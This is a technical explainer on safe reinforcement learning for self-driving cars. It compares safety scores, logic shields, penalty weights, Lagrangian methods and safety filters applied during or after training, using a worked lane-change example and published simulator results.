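An action passes if its score is at least zero. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the opposite sign and measure the worst violation, so lower values are safer in their paper. With the sign reversed, their equation for the safest continuation is:

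S*(s, a) = min{ m(s), maxₐ′ S*(s′, a′) }

The safety score is either the present margin or the best score available from the next state, whichever is worse. The equation assumes that each action has only one possible result, so using it requires predicting what other drivers will do.

Suppose the driver on the left does not brake. If the car completes the lane change and accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 25 metres to 5 metres, and the score under the current policy is −5. But the car could turn back and leave the left lane after 1.5 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by about 15 metres to 15 metres, so the score under the safest continuation is +5.

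The difference is even bigger for hard braking. If the car brakes to a standstill, and the driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 22 metres to 3 metres, and the score is −7. If the car releases the brake at once, the score stays near +15.

A positive S* therefore means that an escape exists, but the car must still take it. A filter using this score would let the car start moving left, check again at every step, and force it back just before it could no longer return. This could be safe with perfect predictions, but it would alarm passengers. Scoring under the current policy blocks the move from the start, but a policy that merges badly can make a harmless first action fail the check.

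Discounting affects this score as well. Li, Kim and Herbert describe a version that can be learned step by step, in which the right-hand side becomes:

(1 − γ) m(s) + γ min{ m(s), maxₐ′ S*(s′, a′) }

Discounting by γ mixes the present margin into the forecast. Suppose the margin is 15 metres now and will unavoidably drop to −5. With γ = 0.9, the score is still positive, and so "safe", three steps before the drop. With γ = 0.99, it is last positive 29 steps before the drop. The score approaches the true value only as γ approaches 1.

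### Logic rules and uncertain perception

All these definitions take the state as given, but a car may be unsure whether there is anything in the next lane. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, combine that uncertainty with written rules. A neural network reads the sensors and gives the probability of each relevant fact. Rules state how likely a crash is if certain facts hold and the car takes a certain action. The score is the total probability of all the combinations of facts and outcomes in which no crash occurs:

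S(s, a) = P(safe | s, a)

Suppose the sensor data give a 0.6 probability that a fast car is close behind on the left, and a rule assigns a 5 per cent chance of a crash to changing left in front of such a car. The safety score for changing left is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.97. A yes/no shield has to round the 0.6 up to 1 and block the move. If the probability were 0.4, the shield would round it down to 0 and treat the move as perfectly safe, despite a 2 per cent risk of a crash.

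Yang and colleagues compared the probabilistic method with the yes/no shield in three simple games, using sensors more than 99 per cent accurate. The probabilistic method led to 24.5 per cent fewer safety violations. Some of this improvement comes from its training method, which also penalises unsafe policies. In the car-racing game, where a violation meant driving onto the grass, the yes/no shield led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass around the car but did not measure the car's momentum.

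In a version of Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30 per cent, but the time to evaluate the rules rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds. A car with about 90 milliseconds for everything from sensing to command would hardly have time to look two steps ahead.

The score also depends on having the right rules. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), Yang gives the example of a car facing a probable red light. Accelerating scores 0.28 and turning left scores 0.92. Doing nothing scores 1 because no rule mentions it, even if the car then rolls through the light. For the same reason, a rule set that covered only lane changes would give hard braking behind the truck a score of 1.

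The table applies all five definitions to the lane change. The margins are calculated assuming the safest continuation, and the logic rules cover only lane changes that start now.

| Candidate action | Yes/no check | No collision in 10 s | Minus expected cost | Worst margin | Logic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left now | 0 | 0.970 | −5.0 | +5 m | 0.970 |
| Wait for a gap, then change | 1 | 0.9995 | −0.55 | +15 m | 1 |
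| Stay behind the truck | 1 | 0.9999 | −0.01 | +15 m | 1 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0.9950 | −2.0 | +15 m | 1 |

The yes/no check and the logic rules exclude only the immediate lane change. A threshold of 0.999 on the collision probability and a cost limit of 1 each exclude both the immediate lane change and hard braking. All four actions are safe when judged by the worst margin.

### Why the safety network is harder to train

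At ten decisions a second, the reward network gets 36,000 rewards from an hour of driving, which almost always includes no collisions. Even the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers over millions of miles, contains only a limited number of crashes and near-crashes, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). A safety score of 0.9995 corresponds to five collisions in 10,000 attempts, and a score of 0.9999 to one. After 3,000 attempts without a collision, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

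Developers compensate by giving failures more weight. Qu and colleagues count each collision example 20 times as heavily as a safe one, and Ju and colleagues fill 80 per cent of each training batch with unsafe examples. This keeps a network from learning to predict "safe" every time, but it inflates the predicted risk. With a weight of 20, a network that fits its data perfectly predicts a risk of about 1 in 500 when the true risk is 1 in 10,000. Staying behind the truck would then score 0.998, and all four actions would fall below a threshold of 0.999 unless engineers corrected the scores or the threshold.

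Near misses are more common than crashes, so they are an obvious substitute for them as training labels. Luo and colleagues mark a near miss whenever either vehicle brakes or swerves harder than in 95 per cent of comparable moments. Training on these labels made FutureRisk better at ranking collision-free drives by how violent the evasive action was, raising the correlation from 0.08 to 0.28. It also made FutureRisk slightly worse at identifying actual collisions. Its result on the DeepAccident test fell from 0.821 to 0.793. Hard braking may show both that a driver was in danger and that the driver responded in time.

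Other methods try to learn more from existing crashes. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning* trains a network on which of two situations is riskier, so nobody has to assign a number to either. The network learns a ranking, so a threshold such as 0.999 has no direct meaning. *RiskProp* (2026) learns from collision labels alone and adds constraints on how the predicted risk develops. This avoids having to decide subjectively when an accident "starts", and it worked about as well as training the same model on more detailed labels.

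Recordings of good drivers also rarely show what follows a mistake, so Qu and colleagues stage mistakes in simulators. They let half-trained driving programs drive, add random noise to their commands, and script events that keep the throttle open where a skilled driving program would brake. The script does this only while the skilled program could still stop in time. Each run continues until the simulator ends it, so the data include the consequences.

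Even with plentiful data, a network may learn that braking leads to collisions, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. To counter this, Qu and colleagues copy each manoeuvre with more braking and penalise the network if it rates the copy as riskier. This is sensible when the hazard is in front. But when the car is behind the truck and another car is 25 metres back, braking harder is riskier, so the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

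Simulated crashes also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. If the simulated driver in the left lane always brakes promptly, "change left now" will look safe, but a real driver may be looking at a phone and brake late. Ju and colleagues found a similar problem in their robot. One version of their critic used the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. When the robot was shoved hard on rough ground, this version once predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the next state scored close to 1. Both the prediction and the outcome came from a simulator, so errors could be larger on a real road.

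### What a collision score leaves out

A collision label gives the same value to a car that kept a wide gap and a car that avoided a crash by a fraction of a second. It can also miss a crash that is about to happen. In one scenario that Luo and colleagues tested, a planned path took the car from 57.8 metres to 3.4 metres from another vehicle over the four-second test, and the gap was still closing at about 4 metres per second when the test ended. The path counted as collision-free, though at that speed the car would have hit the other vehicle in less than a second.

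The label also omits severity, so a scraped bumper and a fatal crash both count as one collision. At equal mass, an impact at 10 metres per second involves four times the energy of one at 5, so two actions with the same collision probability can differ greatly in expected harm. The label does not record who is harmed either. A pedestrian is far more vulnerable than someone inside a car, and passengers have agreed to the ride in a way that other road users have not. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses this issue by studying collective risk in motion planning.

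The self-driving car can also cause a crash without being in it. If it pulls out and the driver on the left brakes so hard that a third car hits that driver's car from behind, the self-driving car's collision score doesn't change. Ford's safety agent partly accounts for this by counting moves that force others to stop or change direction.

Traffic law needs separate treatment because an illegal move can be physically safe. For example, running a red light at an empty junction at night may carry almost no risk of collision. Qu and colleagues therefore have their network predict red-light and stop-sign violations separately from collisions. Designers can then set a limit for each, or combine them into one cost by deciding how many violations count as much as one collision.

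## Ways to combine reward and safety

Behind the truck, the car has two scores for each action but can take only one action. The two-score rule discards every action below the threshold and takes the most rewarding of the rest. A simpler method adds the scores together, with a weight w on safety:

chosen action = the a with the highest R(s, a) + w × S(s, a)

Changing lanes immediately has a reward score of 0.90 and a safety score of 0.970, while waiting for a gap has scores of 0.75 and 0.9995. If the total is the reward score plus w times the safety score, waiting has a higher total than changing lanes immediately only if w is greater than (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.9995 − 0.970), or about 5.1. If w is above 625, staying behind the truck has the highest total. For any w between 5.1 and 625, the car waits for a gap, as it would with a safety threshold of 0.999.

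A weighted sum can therefore get this decision right. The argument for keeping the scores apart rests on four broader claims:

- With a weighted sum, enough reward can outweigh any risk.
- Reward and failure need different training data and different time horizons.
- Engineers can inspect a separate safety score.
- Engineers can change the threshold without retraining the reward network.

### Trading risk for reward

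The weight w determines how much collision risk counts against reward. With w = 10, each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.1 from an action's score. Changing lanes now earns 0.15 more reward than waiting but carries 2.95 percentage points more risk, which subtracts 0.295, so the car waits.

Now suppose that roadworks will soon close the left lane, so a car that waits may miss its chance to overtake. The reward score for waiting falls from 0.75 to 0.55. Changing lanes now gains 0.35 in reward, which is more than the 0.295 penalty for the extra risk, so the car pulls out in front of the faster traffic even though the danger is the same as before. With a threshold of 0.999, the car would still wait.

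Researchers have often set the penalty for a collision far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a car that drives normally but crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published reward formulas that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashing car the higher total reward.

Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better under each of nine reward formulas. Even under the strictest, driving could score better than staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine formulas came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their formulas, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until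 the car drove acceptably.

These results could just mean that the weights were wrong. Knox and colleagues recommend better reward formulas rather than a separate safety score, and they argue that a correctly weighted fuel cost would have almost no effect on collisions. Every drive also trades some risk for progress, since a parked car is safer than a moving one. The two-score rule makes this trade too. It allows a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 for even the smallest gain and rules out any higher risk regardless of the gain. Its advantage is that the designer sets the highest acceptable risk directly, and changing the reward does not change that limit.

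### Making the penalty large enough

Another response is to penalise failure so heavily that no reward can make up for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how heavy the penalty has to be when each action is either safe or certain to lead to failure. Suppose the reward for a step lies between r_min and r_max, an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and the car receives −C at every step after a failure. The best possible result of an unsafe action is H steps at the maximum reward, followed by the penalty for ever. The worst possible result of a safe action is the minimum reward for ever. Every unsafe action ranks below every safe one if:

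C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The penalty C must be larger when the designer discounts the future more heavily. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and a collision is 40 steps away, C has to exceed about 0.5 when γ is 0.99, 67 when γ is 0.9, and 1.6 million when γ is 0.7.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. They assume that each action has one definite outcome and that, once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time. Under these assumptions, any failure penalty above some finite threshold ensures that the best policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails. A single reward with a large enough penalty then works as well as a separate safety limit.

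In traffic, however, even good actions carry small risks, so a very large penalty makes the car too cautious. With w = 1,000, the car would stay behind the truck, because waiting and then changing lanes would add 4 in 10,000 to the risk, which would increase the penalty by 0.4 but the reward by only 0.25. If the penalty is large enough, the car always chooses the action with the lowest risk, and the reward matters only when risks are tied.

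Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty cannot reliably reproduce a limit that allows some risk. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a rewarding one that leads to failure. The best policy within the risk limit takes the dangerous action 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the dangerous action; if it is above 10, by never taking it. At 10, every mixture of the two actions earns the same total, including the policy that always fails.

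Large penalties also cause practical problems. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a needlessly large one can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. A car that crashes often early in training may also learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

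Kalweit and colleagues compared how quickly two learners found the best policy on small decision trees with tempting but unsafe branches. One learner received a penalty of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. For the other, they removed unsafe actions from the learning process. The second learner needed 25 per cent fewer samples when the tree had one tempting branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer when it had ten.

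### Different data and time horizons

Because collisions are rare, developers often train safety networks on staged failures and give those examples extra weight. The same data would be poor for training a reward network, which would learn little about ordinary overtaking from examples that are mostly emergencies.

Safety and reward also have different time horizons. A collision after "change left now" would come within about four seconds, while the benefit of passing the truck builds up over half a minute. With a single reward, the designer must choose one discount factor for both. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward 30 seconds away keeps only 5 per cent of its value. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 74 per cent, but a collision three minutes away then counts for 17 per cent of its full penalty, even though it depends on traffic the car cannot yet see. Kalweit and colleagues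 therefore apply limits over a short period, in which the car can predict the traffic, and add up rewards over a much longer one.

This argument supports using two scores, but not necessarily two networks. Kalweit and colleagues used one network with several outputs to estimate both the reward and the number of lane changes in the next ten seconds, because this made training faster. The drawback is that both outputs depend on the same internal description of the traffic, so a mistake in it can make both wrong.

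### Inspecting the safety score

With w = 10, the weighted totals for changing now and for waiting are 10.60 and 10.745. An engineer cannot tell from these totals alone that one action carries 60 times the collision risk of the other. A separate safety score of 0.970 makes the risk clear, and engineers can test it by simulating 1,000 moves with that score. About 30 should end in a collision.

A designer who prefers the weighted sum could log its two parts, but the software would then have to estimate each part separately. It would still have two scores and would only combine them differently. Being able to inspect the scores is therefore a reason to estimate them separately, but not a reason to choose a threshold over a weighted sum. Inspection is also limited, because an engineer cannot tell from the number 0.970 which vehicle makes the move dangerous.

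### What a threshold ignores

Safety differences above the threshold don't affect which action the two-score rule selects. Suppose two actions pass the threshold on an emptier road. One has a reward score of 0.600 and a safety score of 0.9991, and the other has 0.595 and 0.99999. The rule selects the first action, which has 90 times the risk for an extra 0.005 of reward. A weighted sum with w = 10 selects the second, which most passengers would prefer.

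No single weight w makes the weighted sum agree with the threshold in every state, because w would have to be below 5.6 on the emptier road and above 11.9 with the roadworks ahead. The threshold gives the better answer near the roadworks, but the weighted sum does on the emptier road.

A designer can combine the two by applying the threshold first and then ranking the actions in the safe set by R + wS. With w = 10, the car waits for a gap behind the truck, with or without the roadworks, and takes the much safer action on the emptier road. The designer must again choose a weight, but a poor choice can't let through an action below the threshold. The ranking also relies on tiny differences between safety scores close to 1, which may be smaller than the safety network's errors.

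Instead of adding, Mhamed and Gu multiply each reward by the estimated probability that the agent stays within its cost limit. Applied to the scores behind the truck, this gives 0.90 × 0.970 = 0.873 for changing now and 0.75 × 0.9995 = 0.750 for waiting, so the car pulls out even though waiting is safer. Mhamed and Gu found the same weakness in a small example, where an action that broke the limit half the time still scored highest. To correct this, they raise the probability to a power k. With k = 7, waiting scores 0.747 and changing now scores 0.727, so the car waits.

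As k grows without limit, only an action that is certain to be safe keeps its reward, so the product becomes a safety threshold of exactly 1. None of the four actions behind the truck would meet it. The method also needs rewards that are never negative, because multiplying a reward of −1 by a safety probability of 0.5 gives −0.5, which would make a dangerous action score higher than a safe one with the same reward.

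### Learning the penalty weight

Instead of guessing a weight, a designer can state a limit and let the software find the weight. This is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. The software trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the weight λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here d is the limit on the average cost, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises when the policy's average cost is above d and falls when it is below d.

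Suppose the cost is the risk of a collision, the limit is 0.001, λ starts at 1 and η is 10. For simplicity, the car faces only the decision behind the truck and always takes the best action under the current weight. At first it changes lanes immediately. The collision risk then exceeds the limit by 0.029, so λ rises by 0.29 at each update. Waiting becomes the better choice when λ passes 5.1. After 15 updates λ is 5.35, and the car starts to wait.

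Waiting has a risk of 0.0005, which is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.005 at each update. After 54 more updates λ drops below the switching point, and the car pulls out again. In the long run the car pulls out once in about 59 decisions. Its average risk is exactly 0.001, as the designer asked, but each time it pulls out it has a 3 per cent risk of a collision.

In real training, the policy changes gradually and the weight reflects many situations at once, so the pattern is less regular. The weight can still swing back and forth, and the final policy may depend on when training stops. Mhamed and Gu developed their method partly because learning the weight can be unstable. Even so, with the Lagrangian method the designer doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize collisions.

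### Adding the filter after training

The easiest way to apply a threshold is to train the reward network without limits and add the filter when the car chooses an action. IBM's selection loop works like this. Engineers can then change the threshold at any time without retraining the reward network.

The trouble is that the reward scores include benefits from later moves that the filter will block. Kalweit and colleagues demonstrate this with an abstract decision tree, which translates easily to the road. Suppose the car behind the truck has to leave the motorway at the next exit. It has three possible routes:

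| Route | Total reward | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake, then cut in front of the truck to reach the exit | +3 | no |
| Overtake and miss the exit | +1 | yes |
| Stay behind the truck and take the exit | +2 | yes |

A network trained without the filter gives overtaking a value of 3, which the car earns only if it cuts in afterwards. Staying behind the truck has a value of 2, so the car overtakes. The filter allows this because overtaking is safe in itself. But when the car tries to cut in, the filter blocks the move, and the car can only drive past its exit. It earns +1, although it could have safely earned +2 by staying behind the truck.

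### Training with the filter in place

Kalweit and colleagues solve this by changing one part of the Q-learning update. When the learner looks for the best action in the next state s′, it considers only the actions in the safe set there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over safe a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The best safe move after overtaking is to drive past the exit, so the value of overtaking falls to 1. Staying behind the truck is still worth 2, so the car stays behind it and takes the exit.

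This weakens the claim that engineers can change the threshold without retraining the reward network. Suppose they later find that cutting in is safe enough and lower the threshold to allow it. The network trained without the filter already scores overtaking at 3, so the car takes the better route at once. The network trained with the old filter still scores it at 1, so the car stays behind the truck until engineers retrain it. A designer has to choose between reward scores that suit one threshold and scores that work with any threshold but can make the car miss its exit.

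A penalty also works in this example because the unsafe route has a definite outcome. Any penalty above 1 brings that route's total below 2. The table compares the four methods, with the weighted sum built into the reward formula.

| Method | Total in the exit example | To change the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +2 if the penalty exceeds 1 | choose a new penalty and retrain |
| Learned penalty weight | +2 once the weight exceeds 1 | set a new limit and retrain |
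| Filter added after training | +1 | change the threshold |
| Filter in place during training | +2 | change the threshold and retrain |

### The lane-change experiment

Kalweit and colleagues tested the methods in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car could stay in its lane, change left or change right, while SUMO's controller handled acceleration and the distance to the vehicle in front. The reward was highest when the car drove at its desired speed. The car could change lanes only when it was safe and at most twice in ten seconds, and it had to move right when it had at least ten seconds of clear road in both lanes.

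Every method learned from the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a car that chose its actions at random. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Kalweit and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

The researchers compared filtering during training with three alternatives. One subtracted weighted penalties from the reward, another added penalties to the error that training minimises, and the last applied the filter only when choosing an action. They tried 50 random weight settings for each penalty method. Some settings produced a fast car that often broke the comfort and keep-right rules, and others produced a slow car that rarely broke them, but none gave both high speed and few violations.

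The car trained with the filter was the only one to satisfy every limit at every step. It also drove close to its desired speed, and its results varied least between runs. The car with the filter added after training did worst, since it did not change lanes in any of the ten runs. One possible reason is the limit of two lane changes in ten seconds, which the software checks by predicting what the policy will do next. A policy trained without the limit may change lanes so often that the software predicts any new change will lead to breaking it.

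The experiment provides little evidence about collisions. The safety check was a fixed rule, not a learned network. It assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed and used a standard following-distance formula to decide whether a lane change was safe. Staying in the lane always counted as safe. All the methods used this check when choosing actions, so none broke the safety limit, and they differed only in speed, comfort and keeping right.

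The second penalty method was not a full test of the Lagrangian approach either, because Kalweit and colleagues picked its weights by random search and kept them fixed during each run. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weights as it learns.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained the filtered method on HighD, the recordings of German motorways. They used the five seconds before and after each lane change, which gave about 20,000 transitions with 5,000 lane changes. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, the resulting car drove as well as the one trained in SUMO. With 50 or more vehicles, the performance gap was larger. The method can therefore learn from human driving without a simulator, but they did not test the result on a road.

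### When filtering costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can still find the best safe policy when a perfect filter keeps it from ever trying a dangerous move.

Their definition of safety is strict. They call an action safe only if it always leads to a state from which the system can avoid failure for ever, with certainty. A perfect filter φ turns every proposed action a into an action φ(s, a) that it lets the system carry out, and it has two properties:

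- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and stays the same, and that training starts in states from which failure is avoidable. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that neither the rewards nor the behaviour of the environment changes over time. Three results follow:

- The system never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
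- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best possible total in the filtered environment, then the same policy with the same filter comes within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The last result follows from a simple observation. The learner may propose any action, but the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions alone. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

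max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

V(s′) is the value of the next state. On the left side, that state results from the filtered action. The two sides are equal in every state, so both problems have the same best total.

This agrees with the exit example, in which the car missed its exit because it had trained without the filter, a case the theorem does not cover. In the setup of Oh and colleagues, a car can overtake during training and propose to cut in, but the filter makes it drive past the exit, and it receives +1. It learns that overtaking is worth 1 and stays behind the truck. The filter has to be present during training, although the learner needs no information about it.

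Real traffic does not meet the strict definition of safety. None of the four actions behind the truck has a safety score of exactly 1, so a filter that required a score of 1 would block all of them. Part of the argument still holds if the threshold is 0.999. As long as the filter stays fixed and leaves at least one action in every state, the best policy in the filtered environment is the best one the filter permits, but it is no longer guaranteed never to fail. If the safety network keeps learning, the filter changes and the theorem does not apply.

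Oh and colleagues tested their method with a small simulated vehicle in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In one task, the vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside four walls. They trained each method five times. They tried two learned filters, one of which used a network's safety estimate directly. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the vehicle could safely slow to a near standstill.

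The simulating filter prevented every violation in both tasks. The filter that used only the network's estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. The comparison methods were ordinary reinforcement learning that ended a run after a violation, and constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost. With either filter, the vehicle earned at least as much reward as with the comparison methods. On the circle, the vehicle learned fastest and earned the most reward with the simulating filter, probably because it wasted less time driving into walls.

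The conditions were favourable because the obstacles did not move, the filter could use the simulator to look ahead, and a stationary vehicle was always safe. On a motorway, by contrast, a car that stops may be hit from behind. The violation counts also cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps in which the vehicle learned its task, not the further 2 million needed to learn the fallback policy. Oh and colleagues did not try adding a filter after training, so their experiment cannot show how much worse that would have been.

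### Learning from corrected actions

A filter that replaces actions complicates the training data. Suppose the policy proposes "change left now" and the filter makes the car wait. The reward that follows results from waiting. Oh and colleagues can record that reward under the proposed action because they treat the filter as part of the environment. But a network trained this way may give "change left now" a high score only because the filter always replaces that action, and the score would be badly wrong without the filter.

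*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the reward under the action that the car carried out. The policy proposes a target point up to 10 metres ahead. A filter then predicts the path to it and checks that the safety margin never shrinks too quickly from one step to the next. If the path fails, the filter looks for another target. The policy learns from these corrections, and another network predicts how often the filter will intervene later, so that the car can avoid those situations.

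Li and colleagues also calibrate the value estimates. A network can easily overestimate the value of actions that were rare in its training, so training lowers those estimates. If it lowers them too far, the car stops using good behavior it had already learned. The calibration therefore compares each estimate with the total reward the car actually earned from that state, and gradually stops lowering the estimate as it falls below that total.

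They first trained the policy on recorded driving in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and then let it practise for a million steps with the filter on. They repeated this five times, and the table gives the average results. For the learned policies, the first two columns of results come from tests with the filter off, and the last column comes from tests with it on.

| Version | Total reward | Safe arrivals | Actions corrected |
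|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 309.1 | 70% | 3.33% |
| Practice with value estimates only | 278.2 | 42% | 37.11% |
| Full method without calibration | 338.0 | 92% | 2.50% |
| Full method | 352.3 | 100% | 0.72% |
| Fixed controller with the same kind of filter, no learning | 350.0 | 100% | – |

The policy that learned from value estimates alone got worse during training and eventually needed corrections for more than a third of its actions. This shows that putting a filter in the training loop is not enough to produce a good driver. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the long run and a policy that always keeps its filter. Calibration added 14 points of reward and reduced the correction rate from 2.50 to 0.72 per cent. Yet the full method beat the fixed controller by only 2.3 points, and its results had a standard deviation of 2.1 across the five runs.

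Li and colleagues then tried the method on a small uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle completed a figure-of-eight course around two obstacles in 15.4 seconds, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller. On a corner it had never practised, it succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 85 per cent for the fixed controller. With 20 trials each, the difference is two successes, which could easily be chance.

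### Correcting actions at intersections

Some designs adjust an unsafe action instead of replacing it. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines this adjustment with a learned penalty weight for a car crossing intersections without traffic lights. The car controls steering and acceleration directly, so it has no fixed list of actions to filter.

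The design uses two networks to estimate reward and two safety critics to estimate future cost, which depends on predicted collisions. It takes the lower reward estimate and the higher cost estimate so that errors tend to be cautious. The Lagrangian method trains the policy to propose a roughly safe action. If the estimated cost exceeds 0.05, the software changes the steering and acceleration in small steps that lower the cost while staying close to the original action. It stops when the cost falls to 0.05, or after 50 steps even if the action is still unsafe.

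When the car is behind the truck, such a method might turn "change left now" into a slower drift to the left instead of rejecting it. This keeps more of the reward when a small change makes the action safe. But if the nearest safe action is very different, such as staying in the lane, small steps may never reach it. Leng and colleagues use the Lagrangian method to propose the first action because correcting a very unsafe one could take hundreds of steps.

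In a simulator, the car made 500 left turns, 500 right turns and 500 straight crossings, and collided in 1.6 per cent of them on average. The collision rate was 12.6 per cent for a purely Lagrangian method and 13.7 per cent for one that subtracted a penalty from the reward when the car came within half a metre of another vehicle.

Much of the improvement has nothing to do with the safety critics. The new design also has an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns which of the surrounding vehicles matter most, and the comparison methods do not. Leng and colleagues tested the two additions separately:

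| Collision rate | Without safety critics | With safety critics and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| With attention | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Attention alone reduced collisions more than the safety critics and correction did alone, but they still halved the collision rate without attention and cut it by more than half with it. The version without attention is the fairer comparison for the Lagrangian method, and its lead is smaller: 7.6 per cent against 12.6.

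The reward formula in this study gives 100 points for reaching the destination and subtracts 50 for a collision. If these were the only terms, setting off would score better than staying put even if the car crashed on almost two trips in three. The safety critics add a limit that does not depend on the size of the collision penalty. Even so, the best version collided about once in every 60 crossings.

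## Setting the threshold, and what to do when no action passes

The threshold of 0.999 used so far lets the car take any action with a collision risk of up to 1 in 1,000 over the next 10 seconds. This is less strict than it sounds, because an hour contains 360 periods of 10 seconds. If the car took the maximum allowed risk in every one of them, its chance of a collision within the hour would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent.

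### Comparing the threshold with real crash rates

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police recorded about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, when vehicles in the country travelled about 5.2 trillion kilometres. That is one crash every 850,000 kilometres. A car that drove at 80 km/h and used its full allowance would collide about once every 220 kilometres, almost 4,000 times as often. The real gap is smaller because drivers do not report many minor collisions, but it is still very large. To match the recorded rate at that speed, the car would need an average collision risk of about 1 in 4 million per 10-second period.

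The threshold sets the highest risk the car may take in a single action. On an empty road, nearly every action is far safer than that, so a fairly loose threshold can be acceptable if the car rarely comes close to it. For example, waiting for a gap and then changing lanes has a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the rest of the drive carried no risk, the car could do this once every 425 kilometres and still match the rate of one crash in 850,000 kilometres. A designer therefore needs a risk budget for the whole drive as well as a threshold for each action.

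Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found in a peer-reviewed study that its robotaxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats Waymo's own newer figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. A car that routinely took risks of 1 in 1,000 could not achieve such a record.

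### Checking again at every step

A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Each score covers 10 seconds, so each moment of the drive falls within 100 successive scores. Raising 0.999 to the power of 36,000 therefore counts the same danger many times, and gives almost no chance of avoiding a collision during the hour.

The 30 per cent figure counts each moment once, because it divides the drive into 360 separate 10-second periods. It is an upper limit if some action always passes and each score is correct for the way the car will really drive, including its later decisions. The chance of getting through the first 10 seconds is then at least 0.999. Whatever state the car is in after that, its next action also has a score of at least 0.999, and the same is true for every later period.

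The limit fails if the scores assume that the car will drive more safely later than it does. Suppose the car edges left, and the safety network scores each small move as though the car would then hold its position. Each move could pass and still add a new 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision. After 1,000 such moves, which take 100 seconds, the chance of a collision would be 63 per cent.

Frequent checks can also make the car safer than its scores indicate. If 0.970 is the score for completing the lane change regardless of what happens, a car that can abandon the manoeuvre may be safer than that. *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated motorway driver. One network picks a lane and a target point in it, normally once a second, and another controls steering and acceleration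 ten times a second. If a plan passes at first but its risk later rises above the limit, the car drops the plan and immediately chooses again.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Engineers have to show that actions above the threshold fail as rarely as their scores imply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence once this chance falls to 5 per cent:

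(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to several thresholds and lists the actions behind the truck that would pass. The hourly figures assume the car always finds an action exactly at the limit.

| Threshold | Actions that pass | Chance of a collision in an hour | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | wait, stay, brake hard | 97% | 300 |
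| 0.999 | wait, stay | 30% | 3,000 |
| 0.9997 | stay | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.99995 | none | 1.8% | 60,000 |
| 0.9999997 | none | 0.01% | 10 million |

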